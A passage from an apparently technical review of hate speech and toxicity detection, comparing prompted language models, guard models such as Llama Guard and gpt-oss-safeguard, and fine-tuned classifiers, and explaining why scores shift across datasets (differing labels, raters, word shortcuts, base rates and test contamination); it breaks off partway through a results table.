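The success of detailed rules on Bluesky does not mean that longer instructions always help. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, tested three open-weight models with 2 to 3 billion weights on HateCheck. The prompts contained no definition of hate speech, the definition by HateCheck's creators, or a structured one that listed such things as the target groups and possible consequences. The table gives macro-F1:

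| Prompt | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.802 |
| HateCheck's definition | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.800 |
| Structured definition | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.792 |
| Similar examples, no definition | 0.877 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| Similar examples and HateCheck's definition | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.933 |

Only Gemma 2, the smallest model, clearly benefited from a definition, and only when the prompt contained no examples. In the other comparisons, definitions had no significant effect or lowered the score. Similar examples produced large gains, but these are inflated because Bateni drew the examples from HateCheck itself, so the prompt often contained a near-copy of the test sentence with its correct label.

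Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, also got mixed results. They collected 20 definitions from research, official documents, platforms and chatbots, and identified 14 building blocks, such as the target, the form of communication and any exceptions. They then combined these blocks into definitions of different lengths, keeping the wording of each block the same, and tested the definitions on three models and three datasets. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced missed hate speech and sometimes false alarms, but their effect on overall performance differed between models. On HateCheck, Llama 3 and Mistral did best with no definition. The test may have been in their training data, which would make a definition less useful.

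These results are compatible with those from Bluesky. HateCheck uses a fairly standard definition of hate speech, so the prompt may add little to what a model learned in training. Bluesky's exceptions for swearing and harsh criticism are particular to the platform, so the prompt has to state them. The Bluesky test also used much larger models, which may be better at following long instructions. Definitions can matter for older models too. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 missed most toxic comments when they removed Jigsaw's definition. A definition that helps one model may not help another, so developers should test each new version of the policy on the model that will use it.

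### Why Llama Guard did worse than an ordinary model

Some companies fine-tune language models, often called guard models, to recognise harmful content. Developers use them mainly to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Meta's Llama Guard 4 comes with a list of harm categories, which a developer can replace in the prompt.

On ModerationBench's random posts, Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Majumdar and colleagues treat as Llama Guard's base, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. On moderated posts, Llama Guard with the same policy caught 61% of the unsafe ones, compared with 96% for Llama 4 Scout. Llama Guard often missed rude posts and nudity even though the prompt defined both.

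Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on a fixed set of categories. Llama Guard had learned to label certain kinds of content unsafe, and a new policy in the prompt only partly overrode this. The explanation is plausible, but Llama Guard also has 12 billion weights, far fewer than Llama 4 Scout, so the test does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### Guard models trained to follow a policy

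A newer kind of guard model learns to apply whatever policy it receives. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one such model, from Mistral, with 3 billion weights. Its input contains a general instruction, a yes-or-no question and the text to be judged. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", as in the method of Schick and colleagues.

Shieldstral's developers trained it on the same harmful text paired with different questions so that its answers would depend on the question. For example, a text encouraging arson is labelled "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a different kind of harm. The training data contained about 54 million samples. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 0.913 on a test of adaptation to new categories. However, a language model wrote the test texts, and each question covered a single category, which is much simpler than applying a platform's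 full policy.

Shieldstral did poorly on ModerationBench, where it flagged 34% of random posts and had a precision of 0.07. Part of the problem may be how Majumdar and colleagues used it. They put the whole policy in the field for the general instruction, asked ten questions about each post (one for each label and one for other unsafe content), and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the ten together would flag 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, of them. A higher threshold might have helped. Mistral's general-purpose model had a precision of 0.22 on the same posts, but it has 24 billion weights and isn't the 3-billion-weight model that the developers turned into Shieldstral.

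OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the policy in writing before it answers. It has versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each prompt contained several policies and an answer counted only if it was right for all of them. Accuracy was 46.3% for the larger model, 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size and 43.2% for GPT-5. The advantage was smaller on public data. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot, the F1 was 0.793 for the larger safeguard model, 0.767 for ordinary gpt-oss and 0.810 for GPT-5.

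These models still depend on human judgements. OpenAI based them on an internal tool that it had trained by rewarding answers that matched those of human experts. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can write a policy without labelling a training set because OpenAI has already collected labels. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. It also says its safeguard models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform publishes, so internally it uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review.

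Other developers have built similar models. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that reads text and images and must choose its answer from the rules in the current policy. Nvidia's model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), can answer directly or take extra time to reason first. Reasoning raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a custom policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film.

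### Policies with exceptions

Outside tests suggest that exceptions are a particular weakness of guard models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first had about 16 rules that a model could apply separately. The second had about 29 rules, some of which created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. The third expressed a similar structure in invented terms, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules:

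| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only 52% of the time. A platform that only needs to decide whether to flag a post would see far fewer errors. But strictness alone can't explain the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, because GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% on the same test.

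Judging one rule at a time brought gpt-oss-safeguard back to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions. This suggests that it could apply individual rules but had trouble combining them. But the method requires a separate run of the model for each rule, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong with which rule, as Zhang and colleagues did for the models.

A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, despite other evidence that the exception did not apply. Under a toxicity policy, a model could similarly excuse an insult because the post also mentions politics. Language models wrote the test's conversations, policies and labels, but human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

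### Changing the policy by relabelling old cases

Another way to avoid retraining is to keep the rules out of the prompt and store them as a library of past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It works as follows:

1. A language model called NoteCap extracts a post's main claim, topic, style and most suspicious phrases.
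2. A second model turns this summary into a vector.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. Cases that express hostility indirectly need a closer match.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human.

When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases and leave the models alone.

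The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A policy change then altered the labels of 10,000 of them. CaseLaw's average precision across the four levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Since a fifth of the labels had changed, the fine-tuned model's drop is about what one would expect if it had kept applying the old rules.

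The study also tested an open-weight Qwen3.5 model with the policy in its prompt and no examples. Its precision averaged about 50% before the change and 46% after, far below CaseLaw's. This is evidence against replacing examples with rules, at least for a task with fine distinctions between risk levels and a lot of implied hostility. A stronger model might have done better.

CaseLaw avoids retraining but needs a lot of human labelling. Besides the 40,000 decisions in the library, Lu and colleagues used 100,000 annotated posts to train NoteCap. If the policy change affected the same proportion of the library as of the whole dataset, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 cases. A small platform could write a new rule much faster than it could relabel that many cases.

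### Letting a model draft the policy

Writing a good policy takes expertise, but a language model can do some of the work. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Policy Research, a system that starts from a one-sentence definition. The system searches the web for likely gaps and borderline cases, turns what it finds into short rules, removes duplicates and contradictions, and sorts the rules into sections. It then uses the draft to decide what to search for next.

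The researchers gave the finished policies to two small open-weight models and tested them on a public OpenAI dataset. The table gives F1 for the two categories closest to toxicity:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1, hate | Llama 3.1, harassment | Qwen2.5, hate | Qwen2.5, harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.757 | 0.640 | 0.817 | 0.670 |
| Six random examples | 0.728 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.551 |
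| Drafted policy | 0.813 | 0.683 | 0.811 | 0.752 |

The drafted policy beat the examples in all four cases and beat the short definition in three. But six random examples are a weak alternative, because results can depend heavily on which examples a developer picks.

Wu and colleagues also compared drafted rules with an expert-written policy for advertisements, replacing one section at a time. For offensive advertisements, F1 was 0.714 with no section on the subject, 0.786 with the drafted section and 0.893 with the experts' section. The gap between the drafted and expert sections was widest for financial claims, where F1 was 0.597 and 0.833 respectively. Many of the financial rules concerned the company's own requirements for disclaimers, which a web search was unlikely to find.

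## Why does a detector score differently on another dataset?

The prompts learned in the 2023 study were much less accurate on other datasets than on their own. A drop like this has at least five possible causes. The label may mean something different in the other dataset, or different people may have assigned it. The detector may have learned words or topics that happened to go with the label. The share of toxic texts or the best threshold may differ. Finally, the model may have seen one dataset's test texts during training.

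Most comparisons change several of these things at once. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) describes a typical test, in which a detector trained on Wikipedia comments, 9.6% of them toxic, classifies tweets from two datasets with different labels. Excluding spam, 37% of the tweets in one of those datasets are abusive or hateful. A lower score in such a test could have several causes, which need different remedies. A new definition in the prompt may fix a mismatch between labels, but it can't help a detector that treats the word "immigrant" as a sign of hate.

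### The label means something else

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, give the tweet "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as an example of offensive language that is not hateful, because the insult has no protected target. Suppose a detector asked about this tweet always answers "yes", and that the tweet appears in three datasets:

| Dataset | What the positive label covers | Correct label | The answer "yes" is |
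|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments | Yes | Right |
| HateXplain, as the 2023 study used it | Hateful and offensive posts | Yes | Right |
| HatEval, tweets about immigrants and women | Attacks based on a characteristic such as race or gender | No | Wrong |

A detector that always answered "no" would be wrong twice. The labels can change even within one dataset. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) also used HateXplain in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, but they counted its offensive posts as non-hateful, so "yes" would be wrong in the second row too.

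The definition of the label can change a score substantially. For example, a test set might have 20 hateful posts, 30 insults with no protected target and 50 harmless posts. A detector that flags all the hateful posts and insults, and nothing else, has an F1 of 1 if the label is toxicity. If the label is hate speech, the 30 insults become false positives and F1 falls to 40 / (40 + 30) = 0.571.

Real datasets can be very lopsided. In a widely used set of tweets by Davidson and colleagues, 77.4% are offensive, 5.8% are hate speech and 16.8% are neither, according to *Beyond Toxic* (2023). A detector that flagged every tweet would have an F1 score of 0.91 if offensive tweets and hate speech both counted as toxic, but 0.11 if only hate speech did.

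Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of six datasets. They averaged the word vectors in each message, then averaged the messages in each category, and measured the distances between categories. Jigsaw's "toxic" and the "aggression" of a Facebook dataset were far apart, although both serve as umbrella terms for abuse. Davidson's hate speech category was close to HatEval's but farther from a third Twitter dataset's. Word vectors also reflect topic and platform, so these distances don't measure only what annotators meant by a label.

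Fortuna and colleagues also ran Perspective on the six datasets and got very different F1 scores for the same label. Some of the difference comes from how common the label is in each dataset. Perspective scored higher for toxicity on Davidson's tweets than on Jigsaw's comments, but flagging everything would score 0.91 on the tweets and only about 0.18 on the comments. The hate speech results are stronger evidence that label frequency isn't the only cause. Perspective did better on Davidson's tweets than on HatEval, even though flagging everything would have scored lower on Davidson's (0.41 against 0.59, with other kinds of abuse left out).

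Datasets also define narrow labels differently. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, point out that a "targeted" tweet in HatEval must be aimed at an individual, while other datasets also count tweets aimed at groups.

Researchers can test whether a difference in definitions caused a drop in score by relabelling some of the new texts under the old definition and checking whether the score recovers. With a prompted model, they can also put the new dataset's definition in the prompt, but this is a weaker test because annotators may not have followed the written definition. *DefVerify* (2024) found that, for most of the six hate speech datasets it examined, models trained on the dataset failed to recognise things its own definition explicitly mentioned.

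### The raters are different people

Two groups of people can read the same definition and label the same post differently. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate in posts than other annotators did, while middle-aged and older people saw more.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and used GPT-4o to add a surrounding conversation to many of them, which gave 6,822 items. Raters in the United States judged how toxic each post would be to the group it mentioned. Each item got three ratings from members of that group and three from outsiders.

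Group members and outsiders labelled 27.5% of posts differently. Outsiders more often called a post toxic when group members did not, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that group members saw.

Suvarna and colleagues scored detectors against the group members' labels on 669 items. Perspective was 58.6% accurate, OpenAI's moderation endpoint 63.6%, and o4-mini, the best prompted model, 69.7%. About 40% of the full dataset is toxic, so calling every item harmless would probably score around 60%. The study used only group members' labels for scoring, so it can't show how much better the detectors would match outsiders' labels.

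In a training experiment, the choice of raters affected accuracy less than fine-tuning on this kind of text at all. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 64.3% with a prompt alone. Fine-tuning raised this to 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of everyone and 75.2% with group members' labels. The difference between the majority vote and group members' labels is about two items.

The simplest test is to have both groups of raters label the same sample and compare the detector's output with each group's labels. Some datasets already have enough ratings for this. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which evaluates models as if they were human raters, uses 70 comments from Measuring Hate Speech that each have more than 200 annotations.

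### The detector learned words or topics

Toxic posts are rare, so researchers often search for them with keywords. Davidson and colleagues began with a lexicon of hateful terms, and the Facebook dataset came from searches for phrases such as "she is" and "antifa". If most training posts that mention immigrants are hateful, a detector can lower its training loss by treating the word "immigrants" as evidence of hate. It will then flag harmless news about immigration, and may miss hatred of groups that the training data rarely mentions. The classifier trained on HateCheck learned a similar shortcut when it began to treat spaced-out letters as evidence of hate.

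Tonneau and colleagues found signs of this on Twitter. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, in 12 samples covering eight languages and four countries. For each sample, the researchers compared the groups that existing datasets focus on with the groups that the hateful tweets targeted. Detectors did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. In two thirds of the samples, hatred of political groups was much more common than in the existing datasets, and detectors missed it disproportionately often in 10 of the 12.

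The correlation is based on only twelve samples, and other differences between them could explain part of it. For example, the Indian sample had both the highest performance and the largest share of hateful tweets, and the study's performance measure tends to rise with that share.

A more direct test changes only the suspect word. If a detector gives "My neighbours are immigrants" a much higher score than "My neighbours are teachers", the word "immigrants" caused the difference.

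### The share of toxic texts or the best threshold has moved

Precision falls when toxic texts become rarer, as it did for GPT-3.5 on live Reddit comments. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a similar drop on a task unrelated to toxicity. Precision averaged 95.5% on two collections of mostly positive items, but was 18.3% on a third where 10.5% of items were positive.

The base rate, or the share of posts that are hateful, affects how to read the best-known result from Tonneau and colleagues, in which detectors had an average precision of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and a detector that scored posts at random would get roughly the base rate. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, so 9.4% is about 13 times chance. On an academic dataset in which a quarter of posts were hateful, 40% would be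 less than twice chance. The low figure is still a problem for moderators, who have to work with the real base rate, but it doesn't prove that the detectors were worse at telling hateful posts from others on the random tweets than on the academic datasets.

The meaning of a score changes as well. Suppose that a detector's scores are true probabilities on balanced data, so that a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 5% of texts are toxic and nothing else changes, the odds become

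new odds = old odds × (new base rate odds / old base rate odds) = 4 × (1/19) / 1 = 0.21

which is a probability of 17%. A threshold of 0.8 that looked strict on the balanced data would now flag some texts that are probably harmless.

A fixed threshold can also make a method look better than it is. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a method that seemed to raise F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data at a threshold of 0.5. Positive cases made up 21% of the training data and 50% of the test data, so any change that raised the predicted scores would have looked like an improvement.

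Changes in the base rate don't always cause problems, though. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), whose five datasets include HateXplain, tested a confidence cutoff chosen so that a system would answer 80% of texts. The cutoff behaved almost the same after moderate changes in the share of each class.

The best threshold can also change when the base rate doesn't. He and colleagues balanced all their datasets, yet Perspective's best threshold varied between them, so differences in the texts or labels must have caused the variation. For classifiers that detect malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports best thresholds from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

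Researchers can check for a change in the base rate by removing texts from one dataset until its toxic share matches the other's. They can check the threshold by comparing AUCs, or by choosing a new threshold on a few hundred labelled texts and measuring F1 on the rest. If F1 recovers, the detector could still rank the texts and only the threshold was wrong.

### The model had already seen the test texts

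A detector can also score lower on a second dataset because it saw the first one in training. Language models are trained on web text, which may include public toxicity datasets. Edman and colleagues distinguish between models that have seen only a dataset's texts and models that have also seen its labels. They think the first kind of contamination is highly likely for posts from sites such as Twitter, and the second is much harder to assess. A model that has memorised labels could score well on an old dataset and worse on a new one that is no harder.

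Trained classifiers have a similar problem, because toxicity datasets reuse each other's texts. When Edman and colleagues combined 36 datasets, they removed 25,147 duplicates, or 3.7% of the total. *HateModerate* (2023) left out part of the DynaHate dataset because it contained tweets that one of its classifiers had trained on. The same check was not possible for Perspective or OpenAI's service, whose training data is secret.

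Even with access to the training data, searching for matching strings of words misses rephrased copies, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes. That study rewrote the sentences of a common-sense test so that a model couldn't rely on having memorised the originals. The same could work for toxicity, but people would have to check that each rewritten post still deserved its label. Researchers could also keep the labels private or use posts written after the model's training ended. But new posts also bring new topics, so a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination.

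None of these studies measures how much leaked labels raise a toxicity detector's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work, which found that models gain more from seeing test data in training when they are larger and when the data is repeated more often, and that long training on fresh text can reduce this gain.

### What can go wrong for a zero-shot model

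A zero-shot model has not been deliberately trained on any dataset's labels, so it can't learn shortcuts from them or adapt to that dataset's share of toxic texts, as a fine-tuned classifier or a learned prompt can. A few-shot prompt is in between, since its examples may introduce the same problems.

The other causes all apply to a zero-shot model. It has to use some definition of toxicity, its answers will match some raters better than others, its precision depends on the base rate, and its training data may have included the test set. If it gives scores, its threshold may not suit another dataset either. On English text, Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision of 38.8% for a zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B on academic datasets and 4.6% on random tweets. The average precision of Perspective, a trained classifier, fell from 58.9% to 10.1%.

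Zero-shot models also have word associations from their general training. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, tends to flag comments containing "you". *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers treated tweets in African-American English differently from tweets in Standard American English.

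### Is a lower score the detector's fault?

A detector's score may drop on another dataset only because the two datasets were labelled by different standards. In the worked example, the detector gave the same reasonable answer three times and was marked wrong once. Human reviewers have also sometimes sided with detectors against the labels, as they did with some of GPT-4's apparent false alarms in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

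Relabelling can help show whether a detector scores lower on another dataset because the two datasets were labelled differently or because it does worse on the new texts. Suppose a detector's accuracy is 90% on dataset A and 70% on dataset B. The people who labelled A could apply A's definition to 300 texts from B, without seeing B's labels or the detector's answers. If the detector agreed with 88% of the new labels, nearly all of the drop would come from differences in labelling. If it agreed with 71%, the detector would be failing on B's texts. This test holds the definition and the raters constant, but contamination might still account for part of a high score on A.

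Some detections are wrong under most definitions of hate speech. Among the harmless tweets that detectors in the Twitter study scored as most hateful, Tonneau and colleagues found many that only mentioned hate speech. One asked who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Whether other detections are wrong depends on what the dataset labels. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and many of these would be correct detections in a toxicity dataset.

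Reviewing every case where a model disagrees with the label takes a lot of work. *HateXScore* (2026) proposes scoring the quality of the model's explanations to decide which cases people should review. When a model disagreed with the label, people tended to side with the model more often if its explanation scored higher.

For a platform, a detector that applies the wrong definition still makes wrong decisions, but a new prompt may be enough to correct it.

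### Can a model relabel the data instead?

Relabelling would be much cheaper if a language model could do it. Piot and colleagues tested this with small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and DeepSeek-R1 on HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and the Spanish dataset DETESTS. They asked each model whether a message was hate speech, without defining the term, and compared its labels with the majority vote of three human annotators.

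They then asked whether the models' labels could at least be used to rank detectors correctly. They simulated detectors by flipping a certain percentage of the human labels at random, and scored each one against both the human and the model labels. Kendall's τ compares the two resulting rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Labels from | Measure | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | DETESTS |
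|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual humans | Average agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Nemo | Agreement with human majority (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 | Agreement with human majority (kappa) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | Agreement with human majority (kappa) | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nemo | Ranking of detectors (τ) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 | Ranking of detectors (τ) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
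| DeepSeek | Ranking of detectors (τ) | 0.42 | −0.75 | 0.89 |

None of the models could replace the human annotators. The set-up may have made them look worse than they are, because it counted HateXplain's offensive posts as non-hateful and the prompt didn't mention this. It also required DeepSeek's model, which normally reasons in writing before it answers, to reply with a single word.

Piot and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen models can still stand in for humans when the aim is to compare detectors. The rankings are indeed much better than the individual labels, but the simulation makes this easy. Suppose a model's labels match the human ones on a share *a* of texts, and a simulated detector has a share *p* of its labels flipped at random. The detector will then agree with the model on about

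a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

of the texts. This falls steadily as p rises whenever a is above 0.5, so even a poor judge will rank the detectors correctly by accuracy if there are enough texts. With a at 0.7, detectors that are really 90% and 70% accurate would appear to be 66% and 58% accurate. The order survives, although the scores are badly off. Piot and colleagues used F1, which behaves somewhat differently, but they also found large errors in the scores themselves. Llama's labels lowered the detectors' F1 by about 0.35 on average.

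Detectors' mistakes aren't random, and a detector may make the same ones as the judge. Suppose that, in a set of 100 posts, the judge wrongly labels 20 harmless posts with swearing as hateful and labels the other 80 correctly. A detector that makes the same 20 mistakes is 80% accurate by human labels and 100% accurate by the judge's. A better detector that gets those 20 posts right but makes 10 mistakes elsewhere is 90% accurate by human labels and 70% by the judge's, so it scores lower than the worse detector when the judge's labels are used.

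Newer judges are more accurate, but they still wrongly label texts as hateful more often than they miss hateful ones. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model reached 87% accuracy against human labels on machine-written texts. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also objects that replacing human raters on a contested task can hide real disagreement among people. Piot and colleagues themselves advise checking a model's ranking against human labels on the same dataset before relying on it, so some human labelling is still necessary.

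## Which detectors keep their accuracy on new datasets and languages?

On English text, a large language model fine-tuned on labelled hate speech usually classifies unfamiliar datasets more accurately than a similar model given only an instruction. Small classifiers such as BERT, when trained on one dataset, do slightly worse on others than a zero-shot language model. Training on dozens of datasets also helps, but the gain is about half as large on a dataset that was not among them. Outside English, training on English data can reduce accuracy, and in some languages a few hundred labelled examples in the target language help more than hundreds of thousands in English.

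### Ten questions instead of one

Definitions of hate speech differ, but they tend to combine the same elements, such as a protected target, hostility and calls for exclusion. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, reasoned that a detector might transfer better if it judged these elements separately. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model receives the text ten times, each time with a different yes-or-no question. The questions ask whether the text targets a protected group, is hostile to it, contains a slur, dehumanises the group, blames it for social problems, calls for its exclusion, threatens it or encourages violence. The last two ask whether the writer endorses the message rather than quoting it, and whether members of the group would probably feel attacked.
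2. Each prompt explains its question and gives a few examples. The model writes a short reason and then its answer. If it refuses or gives no clear answer, the researchers compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
3. A decision tree, a fixed series of branches learned from a labelled dataset, turns the ten answers into a score.

If a polite comment proposes that landlords turn away tenants of a certain faith, the model should answer "yes" to the questions about a protected target, exclusion and endorsement, and "no" to those about slurs and violence. These answers place the comment on a branch of a decision tree, and its score is the share of training texts on that branch that annotators labelled hateful. In one tree learned from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, a text that endorsed a slur and dehumanised its target, but contained no threat or scapegoating, scored 0.60.

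The tree uses only the ten answers, so it can't learn that a particular word is associated with hate in one dataset. It also loses detail, because two texts with the same answers always get the same score. The language model's weights don't change, but the method is not zero-shot because the tree needs labelled texts.

### What survives training on one dataset

Girón and colleagues tested eight open-weight language models with 1 to 27 billion weights, along with four encoders, which are smaller BERT-type models that process text but don't write it. They trained each detector on Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain or posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, then tested it on the same dataset and on four others, which always included HateCheck and ETHOS, a small collection of social media comments. The table gives average AUCs. For comparison, it includes scores on the same tests from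 zero-shot models, which had no training on any of these datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Language models, zero-shot | Language models, checklist | Language models, fine-tuned | Encoders, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Same dataset | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Four others | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
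| HateXplain | Four others | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Stormfront | Same dataset | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Stormfront | Four others | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The encoder averages exclude one model, DeBERTa, whose training evidently failed. Its AUC on HateXplain was 0.149, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The other encoders did well on the dataset they were trained on but were less accurate than the zero-shot language models on every other dataset. The fine-tuned language models also lost accuracy on new datasets, but they started higher and stayed well ahead of zero-shot prompting. Fine-tuned detectors can therefore still transfer, and how well they do so seems to depend more on the model's size and earlier training than on fine-tuning itself.

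On the training dataset, fine-tuning beat the checklist in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. On new datasets, the result depended on the training data. Fine-tuning won for all eight language models with Measuring Hate Speech, but the checklist won for five of them with HateXplain and three with Stormfront. Measuring Hate Speech was also the best source for the learned prompts in the 2023 study, so a broad training set like this one seems to help regardless of the method.

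Each method also failed badly at least once. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on HateXplain, averaged 0.66 on the other datasets and scored close to chance on HateCheck, while the same model averaged 0.90 with the checklist. The checklist averaged only 0.57 with the smallest Llama, which has 1 billion parameters. Without these two models, the HateXplain averages are 0.86 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for the checklist. The fine-tuned Mistral model had an AUC of 0.92 on HateXplain itself, so developers should test a fine-tuned model on outside data even if it does very well on its own dataset.

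Girón and colleagues conclude that the checklist is more robust, but they rely heavily on relative AUC, which divides a detector's AUC on a new dataset by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on. This ratio favours detectors with a low AUC on their training dataset. With the smallest Llama trained on Measuring Hate Speech, relative AUC averaged 108% for the checklist and 99% for fine-tuning, yet the fine-tuned version had the higher AUC on all five datasets. The failed DeBERTa classifier had the study's highest relative AUC, 194%.

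The evidence that a checklist beats a single question is stronger. The checklist had a higher AUC than zero-shot prompting in 37 of 40 comparisons, even though its trees were trained on other datasets. The gain was largest on HateXplain, where the checklist raised Gemma 3 27B's AUC from 0.605 to 0.802. Splitting up the question may not explain the whole gain, because the checklist prompts also included explanations and examples, and the trees learned from labelled data.

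Questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement had the most influence in the trees from every dataset, which may be why the trees transferred fairly well. The question about a protected target had little influence. Girón and colleagues suggest this is because a text that dehumanises a group already has a target.

The main drawback is speed. With the largest model, answering all ten questions took 2.7 seconds per text on one graphics card, or about 32,000 texts a day, whereas a fine-tuned model processes each text only once. However, a moderator can follow each decision through the tree, and only the tree has to be relearned for a new dataset.

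### Training on 36 datasets

Edman and colleagues tried to avoid dependence on any one dataset by training on many. Their detector, HIPPO, takes a prompt but is a trained classifier, built on a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 that already follows instructions. They collected 36 English datasets with about 650,000 training examples and turned each label into the answer to a question, such as whether the text should be classified as hateful. They then trained a small set of added weights on these questions and answers, which took about a day on one graphics card.

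HIPPO's questions keep each dataset's original labels, whereas earlier collections often reduced them to hateful or not. An insult in the training data can therefore have the answer "yes" when the question is about offensive language and "no" when it is about hate speech. But because the questions don't include definitions, two datasets that use the same word differently can still give conflicting answers.

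To find out how well HIPPO would do on unfamiliar data, Edman and colleagues used leave-one-out testing. They had nine test datasets, and for each one they trained a new model without that dataset's training texts. They compared three versions on 17 tasks, scored out of 100, mostly by macro-F1:

- Qwen3 with a zero-shot prompt averaged 50.4.
- The models trained without the test dataset averaged 56.4.
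- HIPPO, trained on all 36 datasets, averaged 70.3.

Full training added 19.9 points, and training on the other datasets added 6.0, or 30% as much. But several of the 17 tasks have no close equivalent elsewhere in the training data. Two involve classifying the type of sexism in a post, at different levels of detail, and another involves rewriting a toxic sentence politely. A model can hardly learn one dataset's list of categories from other datasets.

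The table gives macro-F1 scores for the five main yes-or-no tasks, which are closer to ordinary toxicity detection. It also includes Qwen3 models trained on a single dataset and GPT-5-mini, the newest prompted model in these comparisons.

| Task | Qwen3, zero-shot | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all 36 | Trained on this dataset only | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18-A, misogyny | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
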